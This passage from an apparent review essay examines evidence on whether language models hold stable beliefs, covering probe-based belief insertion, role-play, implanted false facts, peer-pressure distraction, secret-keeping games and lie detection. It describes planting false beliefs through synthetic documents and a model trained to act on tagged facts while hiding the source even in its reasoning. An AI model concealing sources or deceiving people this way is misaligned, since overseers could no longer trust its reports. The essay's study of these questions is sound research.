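| Ideal recommendation calculated from decoded prior | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The distances are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are zero when two probability distributions are identical. Both models therefore encoded something like the right beliefs, and the one trained on ideal recommendations encoded them more accurately.

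To insert a belief, the researchers averaged a model's activations over cases in which the ideal reasoner was most confident of a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights. They mixed this average into the activations for a new case, across eight layers and 33 tokens, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the new belief implied that it should. The model trained on ideal recommendations scored 0.77, while the other model scored 0.52, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Probes could still decode the belief in later layers, but inserting a new one there no longer worked.

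For the last row, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated exactly which flight was best given the beliefs they had decoded. This improved on the first model's own recommendations by only 0.02, so the first model was using its beliefs about as well as it could. It improved on the second model's recommendations by 0.09, so the second model encoded information about the user that it didn't fully use.

The second model's low score for following inserted beliefs may partly reflect the poor quality of those beliefs. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers inserted the first model's beliefs instead, so it could evidently make some use of better ones. However, the accuracy of the decoded beliefs did not predict how closely either model's choices matched the ideal reasoner's. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a model with the right belief can still be undecided when two flights are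 almost equally good.

This study gives better evidence than the grid-world study that a decoded state can function partly as a belief does, because changing the state changed the model's choice in the way the state's content implied. However, the model was small and specially trained for one task, and even then the effect was incomplete.

### Missing belief or failure to act?

Reports and actions agree most closely when a strong model answers one explicit question. They can differ in games where a player has to work out what others are hiding. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measured how often models' moves were the best response to their own stated beliefs. Where the moves responded to the state of play at all, the margin over chance was 0.19 for a Qwen model, 0.17 for a Mistral model and −0.04 for an OLMo model. But only the prompt asking for beliefs included an instruction to assume a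 perfect opponent, which may explain some of the mismatch.

Decoded states and outputs can differ much more. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the share of dangerous cases identified depends on the threshold for raising an alarm and AUROC doesn't. A model that ranked every case perfectly could still miss half the dangerous ones if it raised the alarm only when it was nearly certain. Its misses would then reflect its preferences, just as someone who expects rain may leave their umbrella at home because they don't much mind getting wet.

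If the threshold isn't the explanation, the model may have believed that the case was dangerous and failed to act on that belief, or the decoded state may not have been a belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers the objection that a probe may find only one component of a richer state that governs action. The paper replies that a model which leaves an accurate and accessible estimate unused has still failed to turn information into action. This is right, but it doesn't show that the model believed the estimate, because a probe could decode the information even if the model's reasoning never used it.

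The paper also replies that the same gap appears between a model's actions and the beliefs it has stated, where no probe is involved. This is better evidence that models fail to act on their beliefs, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's reports can be plausible without reflecting the computation behind its choices, as the paper acknowledges. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. They didn't reliably choose the right option, even though 89% of their written calculations identified it. Missing information is unlikely to explain this, since the answer was already in the text they were continuing.

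A model may fail to act on what it encodes or reports for several reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities. The model may lack an ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or its representations may not be connected to how it selects actions. Methods that ask a model what other people believe before it acts have succeeded, which suggests that models often have the ability but don't use it unprompted. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) adds that a model may get every relevant fact right but fail to combine them. This may be true of the second flight model, because the exact calculation supplied flawless arithmetic about the flights as well as the model's decoded beliefs.

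Researchers could test why gpt-oss-20b walked into walls by asking it whether the way is blocked and then letting it choose a move in the same conversation. If it stopped hitting walls, it had probably not considered the question before. If it answered correctly and still hit them, the problem would be in using the answer to choose a move.

For a representationalist, the model in that second case could still believe the way is blocked, as long as the state with this content guided its other inferences and plans. Similarly, people sometimes push a door out of habit even though they know it is locked. On Schwitzgebel's view, a model that regularly said "blocked" and walked into the wall would be neither clearly a believer* nor clearly a non-believer*, and examining its activations further would not settle which it was.

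## Whether decoded beliefs last when the context or the training changes

A belief should survive changes that have no bearing on whether it is true, but not clear evidence against it. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed normally still believes it when the conversation turns to football, or while acting in a play whose characters drive across the bridge. They should stop believing it if they see traffic on the bridge. To test whether anything in a language model behaves this way, researchers have asked models to play characters, trained them on false documents, distracted them and told them to keep secrets.

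### Role-play

A model that says the Earth orbits the sun will say that the sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes only what a model says or also what a truth probe decodes from it. They used ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five characters who were typical people of a period. For each character, they compiled 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. For Darwin, the first set included the claim that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light.

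The researchers gave some models only a prompt or a list of biographical facts. They fine-tuned others on 300 answers in the character's voice, or put them through a longer process, character training, which also teaches a model to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples (here, incorrect medical advice) makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

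The researchers rescaled the probe's readings so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also made each model assert a false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. They then asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift in probe reading | Stands by false claims (%) | Reasons from false claims (%) |
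|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

After fine-tuning, the models behaved much as a competent actor probably would. They answered as the character 98% of the time when asked who they were, but the probe's readings barely changed. When challenged, the models withdrew most of the false claims, often while staying in character. For example, a model could give up the aether and still answer as Darwin. The models were much firmer about true statements that the character would also have accepted, defending 65% of them.

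Sturgeon and colleagues think that emergent misalignment goes deeper and partly reshapes a model's view of the world. But the comparison is uneven, because the shift of 0.28 comes only from the two of 13 categories of statement that moved the most, denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of people who committed them. The other two figures in that row cover all 13 categories, including neutral ones where the readings hardly changed. Character training also made models stand by false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, with less than half the shift. So a model can become more likely to stand by a claim without much change in what the probe decodes.

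The probe may respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. After fine-tuning, the claims that the characters would have believed scored about 0.43. If the shift was 0.05, these claims scored about 0.38 beforehand, when the model wasn't playing anyone, although ordinary falsehoods average 0. Whatever property the probe measures, role-play changed it little.

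### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change what a model takes to be true, rather than just what it says when playing a role. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of artificial news articles, textbooks and other documents that treated a false claim as established fact, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The 24 false claims they tested ranged from plausible ones about recent events to "egregious" ones, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For comparison, they also tried persuasive prompts and direct edits to the model's weights.

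A model that believed the claim about cakes should use it even when nobody mentions it. Slocum and colleagues asked models for smart-oven code, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Both the document-trained models and the prompted ones usually relied on the false facts in such tasks, though less often when the facts were egregiously false. Models whose beliefs had been edited directly mostly failed to use the false facts.

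To test whether models would keep a false fact when challenged, the researchers either told a model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer according to common sense, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact. Document-trained models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model. Getting a reasoning model to think longer before answering made almost no difference.

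The egregious facts were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Evidently the model still had the correct law, and which one it used depended on the task.

Ordinary truth probes classed most of the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. But they did the same when the new facts came only from a prompt, and the models abandoned those facts under pressure. These probes therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from something closer to acceptance, where a model treats a claim as settled for one conversation.

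This result seems to conflict with the role-play study, in which prompts changed the readings very little. That may be because Slocum and colleagues used prompts designed to convince a model that a claim was true, whereas a prompt to play Darwin gives a model no reason to think Darwin was right about light.

They also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 subjects they had not altered, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to test whether it could tell truth from falsehood on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It failed on all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about slightly earlier events. The falsehoods it identified may still have been beliefs, because the probe seems to have responded partly to how normal a statement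 was, and the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

In a follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to believe any fact that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the fact that the document assumed. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model was easier to argue out of a fact than a model trained only on documents about that fact.

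Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's middle-layer activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. In the original model, a false fact in the tag brought up these words well above the normal level, but in the trained model it brought them up no more than a true fact did. Training also rewarded a later version for not citing the tag, even in its reasoning, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes its success rate harder to trust. The reward did not depend on the activation readings, so they are better evidence that the model was doing more than hiding its source.

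The training also taught the model to answer as the original would when the tag was empty or missing, so if these are beliefs, the model holds them only when the tag is filled in. A person who reads a false claim and believes it usually still believes it after the page is gone.

### Distraction and peer pressure

A model can answer a question correctly every time and still get it wrong when the context is misleading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the model always named Marcelo Viana. When they added misleading context, such as a conversation in which other agents agreed on Jacob Palis, accuracy on the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

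Xu and colleagues suggest that some answers are isolated while others belong to a network of related knowledge that holds them in place. To measure this, they asked about eight neighbouring facts for each question on average, such as other facts about Viana's career. They combined the results like this, where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the rates for its m neighbours:

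score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always names Viana but gets three neighbouring questions right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. Its score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.71. It would score 1 if we counted only how often it names Viana.

The researchers then took questions that four models had answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents interfered, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points in the high-scoring groups and by 23 to 29 points in the low-scoring ones. Related knowledge therefore seems to help, but it doesn't fully protect an answer. These drops are much smaller than the one in the first experiment, so "collapse" describes only the worst case.

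Changing an answer isn't always a failure of belief. If several people confidently name Palis, that is some evidence for Palis, and a reasonable person might waver. In a fairer test, the other agents never address the question and discuss only true facts about the wrong candidate, which give the model no good reason to change its answer. Accuracy in the low-scoring group still kept falling as these facts accumulated, while accuracy in the high-scoring group stayed fairly stable.

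Asking a model to reconsider its first reply often helped. For the low-scoring Qwen3 questions, it reduced the drop under peer pressure from 29 points to 16. The right answer must often have remained available even when the misleading context kept the model from giving it at first.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer whatever text surrounded the question. Under interference, the model was 61% accurate on newly taught facts, compared with 33% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But a belief should change in response to good evidence, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also protect mistakes from correction.

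### Keeping a secret

In the experiments so far, the model had learned something before the test began. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, instead asked models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects, stick to that choice, and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy which option the model had chosen, and continued the original conversation without that question.

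GPT-4o changed its answer in 43% of turns when the options were numbers and in 23% when they were objects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number every time but its object in only 12% of turns. Luo and colleagues treat these answers as readings of an internal belief state and conclude that the state drifts.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the model may not have made an earlier choice that could drift. A model's state depends only on its weights and the text so far. Suppose we start many games with the same ten options, and each time the model replies "DONE" when told to choose one secretly. The text is identical in every game, so the state is too. If the model later says 3 in one game and 7 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE". Asking about its choice also adds words to the text, which produces a new state. Shkolnikov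 uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where the model chooses only when asked, but researchers take its answer as a report of an earlier choice.

Shkolnikov tested this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and found that they could keep to a choice once it was in the text. When the models were only told to choose, their later answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift nearly disappeared. When a model had named an option and its answer stayed in the conversation, it favoured the same option afterwards about 99% of the time.

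The argument rules out a hidden choice that differs between identical games. A model might still settle on the same option every time it sees a particular list, but the spread of answers counts against this, because a settled choice should produce answers more like the 99.9% case. A choice could also be present in the activations without being used to answer the later question. Luo and colleagues call their method probing, but they read the model's answers, not its activations. A more direct test would be to look for an option in the activations at "DONE", change it, and see whether the later yes-or-no answers changed to match.

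*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that the problem is general. Suppose two words both fit everything the host has said, and the next guess is a letter that only one of them contains. A host model that sees only the public conversation gives each possible reply the same probability whichever word is the secret, so it can't be right in both cases. However, a host that always picked "jazz" would never contradict itself, so the proof works only if the secret can vary between games with identical conversations.

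Four models often contradicted themselves when playing Hangman. After four turns, Baldelli and colleagues asked the model to reveal its word in one copy of the conversation, and in other copies asked it about five possible words, including the revealed one. The models confirmed the revealed word and no other in 2% to 12% of games. The best method, which used private notes that the system updated at every turn, achieved this in 76% to 100% of games.

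Unlike people, these models apparently can't hold a number in mind without writing it down. This limitation of memory doesn't show that a model's views about capitals or cakes are equally fleeting, since those come from its training.

### When is a false statement a lie?

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so researchers who need examples of lies to test a lie detector for AI systems have to know what the system believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers seldom know this well enough. A common method is to ask a model a question plainly, then put it in a situation that encourages dishonesty, and count a contradictory answer as a lie. This assumes that the model's belief is the same in both situations.

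Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, and it was very hard to talk it out of this. The effect was weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

The other main example comes from a standard honesty test, in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. In tests like this, Gemini almost always answered as itself again when it was told it could stop role-playing and was asked about itself. The model may not have been lying to anyone, just as an actor who speaks false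 lines on stage isn't lying to the audience.

So a lie detector that flags neither case might be working correctly, because the model may believe what it says in the first and be writing fiction in the second. The guessing games add a case in which a model says that its secret number isn't 7 when it has no secret number. A false answer can also result from sampling, the partly random process that picks each word. When Shkolnikov had models answer counting questions about an equipment log, the sampler sometimes picked the false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability.

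Asking the model what it believes won't settle the question, because a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie about its beliefs. Researchers then have to rely on what it says in other situations, which means making the original assumption again. Smith and colleagues point out that implanting a belief first doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to check that the model believes it. A truth probe could help, but to show that it detects lies, we would need examples we already knew were lies.

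### No stable beliefs, or many local ones?

These results could mean that language models have no stable beliefs and produce whatever the context favours. They could instead mean that models have many beliefs, each active only in certain contexts, like the fragmented beliefs that some philosophers attribute to people. Smith and colleagues say that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, which fits either reading.

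The readings predict different behavior within a context. If a model has a belief tied to a context, the belief should guide its reasoning there, resist irrelevant pressure, and return when the context does. The false law of gravity fits this fairly well, because the model used it in one kind of task and rejected it in another. The facts in the special tag also fit, except that they held up poorly when challenged. The answers that changed when other agents discussed the wrong candidate look more like instability.

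A defender of local beliefs could reply that each new conversation is a new context, but researchers would then have to say in advance which contexts they expect to matter. If any change of wording can count as a change of context, the theory fits every possible pattern of answers.

Human pretence suggests a third possibility, that a model has one fairly stable set of beliefs and sometimes speaks for somebody else. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who can't stand bards. To keep up the pretence and have a good time, Roberta uses her beliefs about the Queen to decide what the Queen would say, but she needn't share the Queen's opinions. The models fine-tuned to play historical figures behaved somewhat like Roberta. When challenged, they gave up most of the characters'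 false beliefs and kept most of the true ones. The models trained on false documents did not behave this way, because they mostly held on to the false facts even when told to say what they actually believed.

Roberta's own beliefs are easy to find because she has a life outside the game. If a smoke alarm goes off, she stops playing the Queen and leaves the building. A language model is always in some context, and the helpful assistant it normally plays is a product of training. It isn't obvious why the answers it gives as the assistant should count as its real beliefs and the answers it gives as Darwin as a performance.

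One way to test whether a model believes what its character believes or is only pretending would be to interrupt the role-play with an emergency that makes those beliefs dangerous. Suppose a model is playing an eighteenth-century doctor who recommends bleeding patients, and the user writes that someone in the room has really collapsed. If the model stops playing the role and gives modern first aid, it was probably pretending. If it recommends bleeding, either it has adopted the false belief in that context or it has treated the emergency as part of the story. To tell which, we would also have to find out whether it took the emergency to be real.
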